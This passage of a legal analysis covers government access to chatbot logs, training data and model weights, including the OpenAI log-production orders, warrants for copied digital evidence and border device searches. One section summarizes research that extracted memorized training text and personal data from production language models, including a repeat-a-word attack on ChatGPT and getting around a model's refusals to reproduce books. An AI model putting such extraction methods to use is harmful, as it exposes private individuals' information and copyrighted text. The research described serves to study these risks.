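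### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The largest known compelled disclosure of chatbot conversations came from a lawsuit between private parties. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles to train ChatGPT, and wanted conversations that might show the model reproducing their work. They first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the results.

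Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 through November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and corporate customers' chats. OpenAI had to remove identifying information first, and a protective order restricts what the publishers can do with the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had failed to explain how users' privacy was at risk given such safeguards.

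District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his conclusion that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. He also stressed that users had submitted their conversations voluntarily and that nobody disputed OpenAI's legal ownership of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles.

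A government department could cite these orders in its favor. If newspapers can get 20 million conversations to prove copyright infringement, a department investigating a possible weapon would seem to have at least as strong a reason to obtain such records. The orders also show that a judge may regard a developer's offer to run the searches as inadequate.

However, the judges were applying the rules of civil discovery (the exchange of evidence between opposing sides in a lawsuit), not the Fourth Amendment. The publishers had to ask a judge for the logs, and the judge heard OpenAI's objections before the company had to produce anything. The logs also came with legal restrictions on their use. S. 2938 provides none of these protections. Stein's emphasis on voluntary submission also looks weaker since *Chatrie*, although his balancing of privacy and relevance doesn't depend on that point.

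Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed identifying details. Names and email addresses are easy to delete, but a user who describes an unusual illness, an employer and a small town may still be recognizable. Longer conversations are harder to anonymize, because the details that make them useful often also identify someone.

### What models memorize

The department in the hypothetical wants the weights, so it matters whether they contain personal information too. Unlike a drive that stores files, the weights can't hold most of the training data word for word. At about four bytes per token, the hypothetical model's 17 trillion tokens of training text would take up 68 terabytes, or 34 times as much space as the weights. But models do memorize some of the text, meaning they can reproduce passages exactly or almost exactly. They are more likely to do this with passages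 that appear many times in the training data.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a language model can reproduce personal information from its training data. They generated 600,000 samples of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used statistical signs of memorization, such as the model's unusual confidence in a passage, to choose 1,800 for checking. They found text from the training data in 604 of these. Among the 604, 46 non-news samples included names of individuals, and 16 samples gave private individuals' contact details.

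Later models have training and filters that discourage such output, but these can fail. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes began producing training text instead. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages, which they confirmed by matching the output against a large collection of web text. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they tested for it.

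In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models released in early 2025. They gave a model the beginning of a book, checked whether it continued correctly and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers got around its refusals. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. A famous novel probably appears in training data many times, in whole or in quotations, so these figures don't show how often a model would reveal a private person's address.

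An inspector with a copy of the weights wouldn't have to get around refusals in the same way. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) fed short passages to models whose weights anyone can download and calculated the probability that each model would produce exactly the next 50 tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. A department could use the same method to test whether a model had memorized a particular email or medical note, without the developer knowing what it had tested for.

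Handing over a model's weights discloses some personal information, but in a form that is hard to use. An inspector usually needs part of the original training text to extract the rest, and the model may generate a convincing phone number that belongs to nobody. User logs are a much greater threat to privacy because anyone who opens them can read them.

People whose information a model has memorized also have weaker legal claims. If the text was on a public website, they will struggle to show a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. They could cite *Carpenter*, which protected a record of someone's movements even though many of them took place in public, but a model's weights aren't a record of any one person. A training set comes closer, since an inspector could search it for a name and collect everything in it about that person. Customers whose private conversations the developer had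 used for training would have the strongest claim. But under Kerr's theory that data are searched when someone exposes them, the department wouldn't have searched even a memorized conversation until the model repeated it.

### Who could object

Users may have Fourth Amendment rights in their conversations but no practical way to enforce them. The developer receives the demand, but the Supreme Court treats Fourth Amendment rights as personal. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), police searched a car after a robbery and found a sawed-off rifle and ammunition. The passengers couldn't challenge the search because they claimed no interest in the car or what police found. Alito relied on this rule in *Chatrie* when he gave no weight to the church inside the geofence, because Chatrie himself had claimed no privacy there.

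In 2017, a federal court in Seattle applied the rule to Microsoft, which had challenged a provision of the Stored Communications Act that lets judges forbid companies from telling customers about government demands for their data. The judge allowed Microsoft to argue that these orders violated its own freedom of speech but dismissed its claim based on customers' Fourth Amendment rights. He acknowledged that some customers might then be unable to enforce those rights, because they would never learn of the demand.

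A developer would therefore do better to raise its own objections. It can argue that the logs are its business records, that copying them interferes with its property, or that the demand is too burdensome. It can also argue that the Stored Communications Act forbids the disclosure, since that argument doesn't require it to assert anyone else's constitutional rights. These arguments would protect users only if the developer chose to make them, and a company that needed the department's approval to release its next model might choose not to.

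Users who sued on their own behalf would first have to show that the government had affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared the government was intercepting their international communications could not sue, because they couldn't show that interception of their own messages was certainly impending. Any user could probably meet this requirement if the department took every log, but almost nobody could prove that their conversations were in a sample of 20 million logs with the names removed. Sampling the logs and removing names would therefore protect users' privacy but also make it harder for them to sue.

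People who appear only in the training data would have the most trouble, because they have no account with the developer and usually no way to find out whether a data set includes them.

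## Warrants and the copying of digital evidence

People whose words are in a developer's data can seldom challenge an inspection, so they depend on limits set before the inspectors take anything. In a criminal case, a judge can set those limits in the warrant. The department in the hypothetical order couldn't get a criminal warrant, but prosecutors could if they had good evidence that, for example, a developer had lied to the government about what its model can do. Congress could also require safety inspectors to get a judge's approval first, and require the judge to impose similar limits. In both situations, the nearest precedents are rulings about copied hard drives.

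### Copying first and searching later

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure gives officers at most 14 days to carry out a federal search warrant, but finding the relevant files on a hard drive can take months. Since 2009, the rule has therefore allowed officers to seize the drive or copy all of it first, and search it later for the material that the warrant names. The 14-day limit applies only to the seizure or copying. The committee that drafted the change declined to set a standard deadline for the later search, because the size of the drive, any encryption and the laboratory's workload vary too much between cases.

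Officers used to search papers on the spot and then take what the warrant named. In *United States v. Tamura* (1982), agents wanted records of payments to one employee of a trading company. Sorting the files was slow and the staff refused to help, so the agents took away boxes and dozens of file drawers to read in their own offices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disapproved and suggested that officers who have to remove relevant and irrelevant papers together should seal them and get a judge's approval before searching further. The court expected such cases to be "comparatively rare", but with computers they are routine. The government now regularly holds data that it had no grounds to take, and courts disagree about what it may do with that data.

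### The warrant for ten baseball players

In 2002, the baseball players' union agreed to a year of anonymous drug tests, meant only to find out whether more than 5% of players would test positive. Comprehensive Drug Testing, a private company, ran the program and kept the list of names and results. Federal agents investigating a steroid supplier learned that ten players had tested positive, and the government subpoenaed the company's drug testing records for all of Major League Baseball. The company and the union asked a court to cancel the subpoena. On the same day, the government obtained a warrant from a judge in another district for the ten players' records.

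That warrant let agents remove far more than ten records, but it required computer specialists, rather than the agents on the case, to sort the data and return whatever the warrant didn't cover within 60 days. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc.* (2010), the agents ignored these conditions. They copied a directory of thousands of files, which included results for hundreds of other baseball players and for people connected with thirteen other sports organizations. The lead agent went through the directory himself and used what he found to get more warrants.

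The government defended this under the plain view doctrine, which lets officers who are lawfully searching for one thing seize evidence of another crime if its criminal nature is immediately apparent. An officer searching a desk for stolen watches can seize cocaine he sees in the drawer. The government argued that because people can hide or mislabel files, agents have to open every file on a computer to find the ones they want, so everything they open is in plain view. The court replied that agents would then have every reason to take as much as they could: "Why just this computer and not the one in the next room". It upheld orders to return the data and to cancel a later subpoena for the same records.

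Judge Bea reached the same result on narrower grounds. The first screen of the spreadsheet the agent opened showed the players' names, but he had to scroll right to see their test results. Before scrolling, he could have copied the ten players' rows into a new spreadsheet, and Bea listed the mouse clicks this would have taken. The other players' results were therefore not immediately apparent.

Bea's approach would work well for model weights, because an inspector can learn from them only by choosing a test to run. If a warrant allowed tests of whether a model can help build a pathogen, an inspector who also tested whether the developer had trained it on pirated books would be doing the equivalent of scrolling right. Training data are harder to protect. An inspector who searched them for papers on viruses might open a folder of pirated textbooks or a customer's conversation about evading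 tax, and the department could claim that either was in plain view.

Chief Judge Kozinski, writing for five of the eleven judges, proposed a stricter approach in which judges issuing warrants would insist that the government give up any reliance on plain view in digital searches. The government would have to design its search to find only the material for which it has probable cause, then destroy or return the rest and swear that it has done so. It would also have to tell the judge about earlier attempts to get the same data and the actual risk that the owner would destroy it. In this case, prosecutors hadn't told the judge that the company had promised to keep the records intact.

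These guidelines are not law. The court included them in its first opinion in 2009. Kerr's *How the Ninth Circuit Tried To End Plain View for Computer Searches* (2009) criticized that opinion for effectively abolishing plain view for computers without admitting it. When the court revised the opinion a year later, it moved the guidelines to Kozinski's separate opinion, which is not binding. A developer could still cite them as a description of a reasonable search.

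### Who sorts the data

Investigators often assign the sorting to a filter team, a group of officials outside the investigation who remove material that the investigators shouldn't see, such as letters between a suspect and a lawyer. Kozinski thought that an outsider chosen by the court should normally do the sorting instead if the company holding the data is not a suspect and the search affects many other people's privacy. The developer in the hypothetical order meets both conditions, at least for its training data.

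Courts have recently had reasons to distrust filtering by the government. In 2025, FBI agents investigating James Comey, the bureau's former director, read messages between Comey and a friend who had also been his lawyer. Prosecutors proposed a filter to a court only after the agents had read the messages and a grand jury had indicted Comey. In 2026, after the government seized documents from Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, a magistrate judge decided that the court itself would review them. The government objected, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia affirmed his decision in *In the Matter of the Search of the Real Property and Premises* (2026).

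A judge could read a reporter's documents but couldn't usefully examine a model's trillion parameters, so a filter team would have to run the tests itself and give investigators only the answers the warrant covers. This would keep the weights away from people with an interest in finding something else. Judge Callahan objected that Kozinski's guidelines would make agencies pay for a second set of specialists who could take no part in the investigation. Her objection is stronger for AI, because few officials can test an advanced model well and an agency might not have enough of them for two teams.

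### Keeping the surplus

The longest judicial argument about surplus data concerned Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant. Army investigators suspected two of his clients of cheating the Army on a maintenance contract. In November 2003, under a warrant for those clients' records, they copied all three hard drives in his office, which also held his own financial records and other clients' files. By December 2004, they had extracted the files they were looking for, but they kept the rest. One agent explained that "you never know what data you may need in the future".

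Tax investigators later suspected Ganias himself, and in April 2006 they got a second warrant to search the old copies for his personal records. They couldn't have found the same evidence on his computers, because he had corrected more than 90 entries in his accounts two days after the Army copied the computers' files. A jury convicted him of tax evasion.

In *United States v. Ganias*, a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut, threw out Ganias's conviction. Writing for the panel, Chin (2014) accepted that investigators usually have to copy whole drives, but held that keeping the irrelevant files for two and a half years was an unreasonable seizure because it deprived Ganias of "exclusive control" over them. If the government could store everything until it found a reason to look, he wrote, every warrant for particular data would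 become a general warrant. British officials had used general warrants to take all of a political opponent's papers in the hope of finding a crime, and the Fourth Amendment requires warrants to specify what can be seized to prevent that.

The full court then reheard the case and restored the conviction. In *United States v. Ganias*, Livingston and Lynch (2016) wrote for the majority that the investigators had relied on the second warrant in good faith, so the evidence could be used even if keeping the files had been unlawful. They did not decide whether keeping the files was unlawful, and Chin's ruling is no longer binding.

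The majority explained why the government might need a complete copy. Prosecutors may have to prove that nobody altered the evidence, and defendants may want their own experts to check it. The owner can't always be relied on to preserve the original, as Ganias's corrections showed. The majority also doubted that a drive is like a filing cabinet from which someone can remove the irrelevant folders, quoting a scholar's remark that "[s]torage media do not naturally divide into parts." A computer may scatter the pieces of one file across the disk and leave traces of deleted versions between them.

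Judges in Washington, D.C., have since disagreed about how long the government can keep such copies. In 2021, Magistrate Judge Harvey refused a warrant to search phone data left over from a closed case, reasoning that people lose control over who sees their data each time someone copies it. Chief Judge Howell reversed him in 2022 because she thought a new warrant protected the phones' owners well enough.

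*Richman v. United States* (2025) shows how a court can respond when the government searches old files without a new warrant. Daniel Richman, the law professor whose messages with Comey the FBI read, had let the bureau copy his computer in 2017 for a limited purpose. The government got warrants to search that copy and his online accounts in 2019 and 2020, and closed the investigation in 2021. In September 2025 agents searched the files again without a warrant. The judge held that keeping the files had been reasonable only as long as the government protected them from searches like this one. She ordered the government to return the files and certify that it had kept no copies, but allowed it to leave one sealed copy with another federal court. Investigators could open that copy only with a new warrant.

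The government asked the judge to reconsider her first opinion but admitted that it couldn't identify a separate set of files that its original warrants had covered. She ruled eleven days after that opinion, in *Richman v. United States* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, that the government therefore couldn't rely on those warrants to keep anything. The government did not have to give up the memos its agents had written about the files.

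Together, these decisions let the government keep a full copy while an investigation is open, and probably for some time afterwards, if it gets a new warrant before using the copy for something else. They impose no general duty to delete. Under the 2009 changes to Rule 41, an officer "may retain a copy" of electronic information. An owner who wants the data back can ask a court under Rule 41(g), and the Ninth Circuit let the players' union do so even though it didn't own the samples or the records. A group representing a chatbot's users might try the same if prosecutors took their conversations. It is less clear that the rule would help against a regulator that had obtained the logs without a warrant.

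### Relevant and irrelevant parts of a model

Training data fit the two-step search fairly well. Developers generally store them in files that record where the text came from and when they collected it, so a warrant could name particular collections, such as biology papers added after a certain date. Inspectors could set the rest aside and later return or delete it.

Inspectors would still have trouble choosing search terms. In *Ganias*, an examiner's first keywords produced more than 17,000 hits on eleven drives, too many to read, so he had to ask for narrower terms. In the hypothetical training set of 12 trillion words, a term that appeared once in every million words would produce 12 million hits. A warrant to search for "evidence of dangerous biological knowledge" would hardly limit the search.

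Model weights can't be sorted by topic. A computer can reassemble a file whose pieces are scattered across a hard drive and copy it without the other files. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that are connected with a topic, but they can't extract its knowledge of pathogens and give inspectors only that, because the parameters that hold it also help the model write poetry and fix software.

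The government could use this to argue that the whole file is the evidence. Police who seize a gun for a ballistics test don't have to say which parts of it are relevant. A warrant can identify the gun exactly by its serial number, and it could identify a model by its version number. This argument seems right but incomplete, because police can answer only a few questions by examining a gun but millions by examining a copied model. A blood sample is a better comparison, since police who take a driver's blood to measure alcohol can also learn other things from it. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Supreme Court gave this as one reason why police generally need a warrant for a blood test but not for a breath test after a drunk-driving arrest.

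If the file can't be divided, a warrant has to limit what inspectors do with it. In a 2015 article that Livingston and Lynch discuss, Kerr similarly proposed restricting how the government uses the data it keeps from hard drives. He preferred this to a duty to delete irrelevant data, which he thought would be difficult to apply, partly because it is hard to say when the duty begins. Restrictions on use suit a model better than a hard drive, but they can't replace deletion, because they wouldn't stop someone from stealing the file.

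For a data center, the particularity requirement mainly concerns place. A warrant to search one apartment doesn't cover the whole building, and a warrant for a leased data center should likewise identify the developer's own halls or racks. This is hard if the landlord moves customers' work between machines, because a rack that runs the developer's model in the morning might hold a hospital's records by evening. The Ninth Circuit raised this kind of problem when it warned that seizing Google's email servers to find a few messages could endanger the privacy of millions.

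### What a warrant for a model might specify

Suppose prosecutors have probable cause to believe that a developer falsely told the government that its model couldn't help make nerve agents. The warrant would first identify one version of the model by its internal name, date and hash (a short code computed from the whole file that changes if a single bit changes). Developers keep many versions of a model, including some from before safety training, and a warrant for "the model" could be read to cover all of them.

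The warrant would state what the inspectors may test. They could ask the model for help with the nerve agents on an attached list, with its safeguards on and off, and could retrain it only to measure its ability to give that help. They couldn't try to extract personal information from the model, study its design for other purposes or use it for the government's own work. The government would agree not to rely on the plain view doctrine. The judge would approve the subjects of the tests, not each prompt, and keep the details from the developer until the tests were over, so that the developer couldn't train the model to pass.

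The tests would take place at the developer's offices, on a machine with no outside connection, much as opposing lawyers read secret source code in a secure review room. Inspectors would leave with the prompts, the answers and their notes. If the government showed that it needed equipment the developer didn't have, the judge could let it take one encrypted copy of the model to a named laboratory.

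The government would have to delete any copy by a deadline, perhaps 30 days after the inspectors received it, unless it could justify an extension. The developer would have to preserve an identical file until the case ended. The government could then keep only the file's hash and use it at trial to prove that the preserved file was the one it had tested. This answers most of the reasons the *Ganias* majority gave for keeping a full copy. If a case needed a second copy, the judge could follow the arrangement in *Richman* and have a court hold it under seal, although few courthouses could protect a file that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

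The warrant's deletion clause should cover every altered version of the weights and any new model trained on the original's answers. In *Richman*, the government had to return its copies but not the memos its agents had written about them. Inspectors who had retrained or compressed a model might likewise claim the result as their own work, even though it could do almost everything the original could. An official would then swear that the government had deleted everything the clause covers, and attach a log showing where each copy had been and when someone erased it. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, which is a good reason to keep the weights at the developer's offices.

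### Whether judges can set such limits in advance

The main objection to a warrant that tells officers how to search is that judges are supposed to decide whether officers may search and for what, and leave the method to the officers. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), FBI agents had a court order to bug an office, and broke in at night to plant the microphone. The order did not mention a break-in, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't have to, because officers generally decide how to carry out a warrant and a court can review afterwards whether they acted reasonably.

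There are also practical objections. Callahan thought judges should develop the rules gradually from real cases because the technology changes quickly. She also pointed out that some of Kozinski's guidelines conflicted with Rule 41, including its permission to keep copies. Investigators also can't always predict what they will need, as the examiner in *Ganias* found with his keywords. Someone testing a model has the same problem, because one strange answer may call for many unplanned follow-up questions.

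These are good arguments against approving every prompt in advance, but weaker ones against limiting the subjects of the tests. Inspectors learn only what they test for, so the list of subjects is arguably part of the description that particularity requires, not part of the method. If an unexpected answer pointed to a different danger, the inspectors could return to the judge, as the tax investigators did before they opened Ganias's personal files.

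Review after the search is also a poor remedy for a developer. Ganias could challenge his conviction, though he lost because the investigators had acted in good faith. A developer facing no charges has no trial from which to exclude the evidence. It could ask a court to order the return of the weights, but this would achieve little if somebody had already stolen them from the government. Limits on where the model is tested and how the copy is secured may therefore work only if they are set in advance.

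Congress could remove most of the doubt about judges' authority by writing the limits into a statute. The Livingston and Lynch opinion recommends that legislators consider this for digital searches and cites the 1968 wiretap law as an example. Under that law, a judge can approve a wiretap for no more than 30 days at a time. Agents must try to avoid recording irrelevant conversations and must give the recordings to the judge to seal when the order expires.

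## Device searches at the border

If officers need a judge's permission to take a drive, the judge can limit what they do with the copy. Customs officers at an airport usually don't need that permission, and often don't need a reason to suspect the traveler either. A department that couldn't get a criminal warrant for a developer's weights might therefore wait for an engineer to carry them abroad.

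### Why officers need no warrant

The border exception is slightly older than the Fourth Amendment. In July 1789, the same Congress that proposed the amendment passed a customs law that let officials search ships for hidden goods subject to duty. The Supreme Court relied on this history in *United States v. Ramsey* (1977), in which customs inspectors had opened envelopes from Thailand and found heroin. The Court held that border searches are reasonable simply because they occur at the border. The country's interest in controlling who and what enters is strongest there, and travelers expect less privacy.

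Courts treat an international airport as the equivalent of a border. They also apply the exception to people leaving the country. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, did so in *United States v. Hamza Kolsuz* (2018). Exit searches matter for model weights because the government mostly worries about weights leaving the country.

The main limit on border searches is that nonroutine ones generally require reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to wrongdoing by that traveler. Officers can conduct a routine search, such as opening a suitcase, without any suspicion. The Supreme Court has interpreted "nonroutine" narrowly. In 2004 it let officers take apart a car's fuel tank without suspicion. The only case it has treated as nonroutine was the 16-hour detention of a woman whom officers suspected of swallowing balloons of drugs.

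US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) searched 55,318 devices in fiscal 2025, nearly eleven times as many as in 2012. Officers looked through 50,922 of them by hand and used equipment to copy or analyze the other 4,396, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Anibowei v. Blanche* (2026), a request for Supreme Court review. Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices* reports that CBP processed more than 419 million travelers that year, which works out to about one device searched for every 7,600 travelers.

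### Manual searches

Three appeals courts ruled in 2026 that officers can look through a phone by hand without suspicion. The Fourth Circuit gave the most detailed explanation in *United States v. Jose Belmonte Cardozo* (2026). Belmonte Cardozo flew from Bolivia to Dulles airport, near Washington, and unlocked two iPhones for a customs officer. The officer opened the phones' hidden photo folders and found sexual images of children within about two minutes. Belmonte Cardozo argued that the search features on modern phones make a manual search as revealing as a forensic one.

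The court disagreed for four reasons. In a manual search, a person looks at what any user of the phone would see, while a forensic tool copies the contents and analyzes the copy. The tool examines the whole device, while an officer's time and patience are limited. It can also recover deleted files and logs that the owner never knew about. Finally, the government may be able to keep a forensic copy and search it for years, long after an officer would have forgotten the details of a manual search.

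The court warned that a manual search could still become unreasonable if it were long and intense enough. Another appeal in the same court may test this limit. NACDL's *United States v. Michael Inofuentes* (2026), a page on a brief by defense lawyers and civil liberties groups, describes a long manual search in which officers ran keyword searches on a traveler's WhatsApp messages.

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, was less willing to consider the details of a search. In *United States v. Daniel Samuel Eta* (2026), the FBI asked customs officers to look through a fraud suspect's three phones when he arrived from Nigeria. Eta argued that the search wasn't routine because officers had planned it in advance, opened several apps and kept him out of the room. Judge St. Eve replied that about a million people cross the border every day, so officers need a simple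 rule.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026), decided on September 17, has the broadest reasoning. Officers at New York's Kennedy airport twice scrolled through the phone of Chinwendu Alisigwe, another fraud suspect, and photographed what they found. Judge Menashi wrote that they needed no suspicion because a phone is property, and the court generally reserves the nonroutine category for intrusive searches of a person's body. That reasoning would also cover forensic searches, although the officers hadn't done one. Judge Lee wrote separately, agreeing that the conviction should stand but not joining the majority's reasoning. The majority opinion is still binding because two of the three judges supported it.

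### Forensic searches

Appeals courts disagree about whether officers need suspicion to copy a device and analyze the copy. In *United States v. Cotterman* (2013), the Ninth Circuit required reasonable suspicion for a forensic search of a laptop. The court compared the search to reading someone's diary line by line, including whatever the writer had erased.

The Fourth Circuit took a similar view in *Kolsuz*. Officers at Dulles found gun parts in Hamza Kolsuz's bags as he was leaving for Turkey without the required export license. They took his iPhone to a facility four miles away and spent a month extracting data, which produced an 896-page report with his messages, browsing history and exact past locations. The court held that such a search requires suspicion of the particular traveler but didn't decide how much. Kolsuz still lost because the officers had relied in good faith on earlier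 rulings.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected this approach in *United States v. Touset* (2018). It noted that the Supreme Court had never required suspicion for a border search of property and saw no reason to require it for electronic devices. In *Alasaad v. Mayorkas* (2021), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, upheld customs policies that required reasonable suspicion or a national security concern for a forensic search, and it refused to add a warrant requirement.

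Travelers can win challenges to device searches where courts require suspicion. In July 2026, a federal judge in Virginia ruled that officers had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching the phones of Osama Abu Irshaid, a US citizen who directs American Muslims for Palestine. JURIST's *US federal judge rules border phone searches of Palestinian American violated Fourth* (2026) reports that these were forensic searches.

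### What officers may look for

Courts also disagree about which crimes officers can use a border search to investigate. The Ninth Circuit has the strictest rule. In *United States v. Cano* (2019), an officer scrolled through a suspected drug smuggler's text messages and wrote down phone numbers from his call log. The court allowed the officer to look at the messages, which could have contained illegal images, but not to record the numbers, because a phone number can't be contraband. Under *Cano*, officers without a warrant can search a phone only for contraband stored on it, and they need reasonable suspicion that it is there before they do a forensic search. Pagano (2023) argues in *Smart Phones at the Border* that this rule is too restrictive because it effectively limits officers to looking for images of child sexual abuse.

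He prefers the Fourth Circuit's approach in *United States v. Aigbekaen* (2019), which concerned forensic searches at an airport in an investigation of sex trafficking inside the United States. The court required a connection between the suspected offense and the reasons for the border exception, such as national security or keeping contraband from crossing the border. An investigation of a purely domestic crime didn't qualify. Under *Alasaad*, officers can look for evidence that a traveler has broken any law the customs agencies enforce. The Second Circuit has no such limit, and the Seventh Circuit held in *Eta* that a manual search doesn't need a separate border-related purpose.

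Critics say that the reasons for searching luggage don't apply to data. Orin Kerr, writing for Reason the day after *Alisigwe*, argued that nobody can hide a person in a phone, that its data aren't subject to tariffs, and that officers search phones mainly to catch criminals. He would require a warrant, at least for citizens. In *United States v. Smith* (2023), District Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that stopping a phone at the border doesn't stop its data, which are often already on a server in the United States. *Alisigwe* now prevents trial judges in New York from following Rakoff. *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights* (Laperruque, 2026) criticizes the Second Circuit for keeping an "archaic standard ill-suited for the digital age".

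The Supreme Court could settle both disagreements, but it declined to hear a similar case in January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Mendez v. United States*. A petition from George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer in Dallas, gives the Court another chance. Officers have searched his phone five times without a warrant, and he says the government still holds a copy of its data from 2016. His attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation (2026) say they filed the petition in August 2026, and it appeared to be still pending in early December.

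### Trade secrets and illegal exports

The closest precedent for a stolen model is the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Haitao Xiang* (2023). Xiang was an imaging scientist at Monsanto, an agricultural company in St. Louis. When he resigned in 2017, the company's security staff told the FBI that he had sent confidential information to his personal email and packets of information to a Chinese competitor. He had also searched Google for phrases such as "as evidence to accuse me". The day after his exit interview, he went to O'Hare airport in Chicago with a one-way ticket to Shanghai.

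Customs officers took his phone, laptop and two memory cards and let him board. They sent the devices to St. Louis because the FBI agent there knew people at Monsanto who could recognize its trade secrets. Specialists copied everything, and on June 20, ten days after the seizure, the agent identified six documents that he believed were trade secrets. Monsanto confirmed this within about a day. The FBI did not get a warrant until July 27.

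Xiang argued that the search was unrelated to the purposes of the border exception. The court called this "absurd", since Congress had made economic espionage a crime partly to protect national security. It thought reasonable suspicion was an appropriate standard for forensic searches but didn't decide whether the Constitution requires it, because the officers had enough suspicion. The court also saw no problem with the FBI and Monsanto helping to search the devices hundreds of miles from the airport.

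*United States v. Roggio*, an appeal before the Third Circuit, involves exports of physical goods. Investigators already suspected Ross Roggio of illegal exports when he returned through Kennedy airport in February 2017. A month earlier, before he left the country, they had discussed using border search authority. Officers took his laptop, tablet, phone and flash drive and searched them forensically without a warrant. A jury later convicted him of illegally exporting gun-making parts to Iraq and of torture. EFF, a digital rights group, argues in a brief that emails about smuggling are only evidence of a crime, and that the border search exception to the warrant requirement should cover only searches for prohibited items themselves. The Third Circuit does not appear to have decided the case.

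A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Jae Shik Kim* (2015). Agents investigating violations of export controls and the embargo on Iran had taken a Korean businessman's laptop as he left Los Angeles. The judge suppressed what they found on it because they were looking for evidence of past shipments and had little reason to think another crime was under way.

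Model weights are more like Xiang's documents than Roggio's emails. If an engineer takes them abroad illegally, the government wants to stop the file itself. EFF's distinction between evidence and prohibited items would therefore help the government here.

### The customs agency's own rules

Officers must also follow CBP's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a directive that took effect on January 1. It lets them do a basic search without suspicion. An advanced search, in which an officer connects equipment to copy or analyze a device's contents, requires reasonable suspicion of a violation of the laws CBP enforces, or a national security concern. A supervisor must approve an advanced search, and a more senior official must do so if national security is the only reason.

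Officers can examine only information stored on the device, not files that exist only on a remote server. They must disconnect the device from networks or have the traveler do so. An airport search of an engineer's laptop would therefore not expose model weights stored only on a server, even if the laptop can log in to it.

The rules on business secrets are much weaker. Officers must treat commercial information as confidential and protect it from unauthorized disclosure, but they may read it. With reasonable suspicion, they can send a copy to outside experts for help understanding it. CBP must normally delete its copies within 21 days after the search ends, but it can keep information that relates to customs or other enforcement matters and share it with other American and foreign law enforcement agencies.

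The directive counts illegal transfers of export-controlled information as "digital contraband". It gives travelers no enforceable rights, and CBP can change it without approval from Congress or a court.

### An engineer carrying weights on a drive

Suppose an engineer at San Francisco airport has a drive containing the one-trillion-parameter model from the hypothetical order. An officer who plugged the drive into a CBP computer just to see what files it held would still be doing a basic search. The officer might see a 2-terabyte file with the model's name, which would reveal almost nothing about what the model can do but could be enough to make the officer suspicious.

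To learn more, the officer would have to copy the file or run it on suitable hardware, which would be an advanced search. The four differences in *Belmonte Cardozo* explain why this deserves stricter rules. A machine would do the examination, it could test abilities that the engineer had never noticed, and the government could keep the copy. But a smaller model installed on a laptop could avoid those rules, because an officer could type questions into it as any user might and arguably be doing only a basic search.

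If the engineer had stolen the weights, *Xiang* would help the government considerably. Officers could ask the developer for the file's hash and check for a match without running the model. Rakoff's objection would also be weaker than it is for phones, because a developer that guards its weights well limits how much data can leave its network. A thief may therefore have no copy on a server abroad and may need to carry the weights on a drive.

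It is less certain that the Ninth Circuit would call the weights contraband. In *Cano*, the court used the term for material that is illegal to possess, and the engineer's employer possesses the model legally. The government could answer that Kolsuz's gun parts were contraband because he was exporting them without a license, and that weights leaving without a required license are contraband for the same reason. That seems a reasonable view of the purpose of exit searches, but *Cano* doesn't clearly support it.

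The engineer couldn't count on the Ninth Circuit's rule anyway. Pagano writes that a traveler's protection depends on where they land, and it can also depend on where prosecutors bring the case. Eta landed in Atlanta, in the Eleventh Circuit, but the Seventh Circuit decided his appeal.

*Xiang* fits less well if the developer is the target. Monsanto was the victim and helped the FBI, whereas the department in the hypothetical wants to inspect a developer that objects. A June 2026 ruling against Huawei, the Chinese technology company, is a better precedent. *Rethinking Corporate Travel Rules After Device Search Cases* (Hanna and Raymond, 2026) explains that federal agents were already investigating Huawei when they twice stopped one of its employees at the Dallas airport in 2018 and copied the laptops he was carrying. A judge in New York upheld the searches. She also held that the employee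 could effectively consent for Huawei, even though its policies forbade him to share company data or passwords, because a company that lets employees travel with its devices takes that risk.

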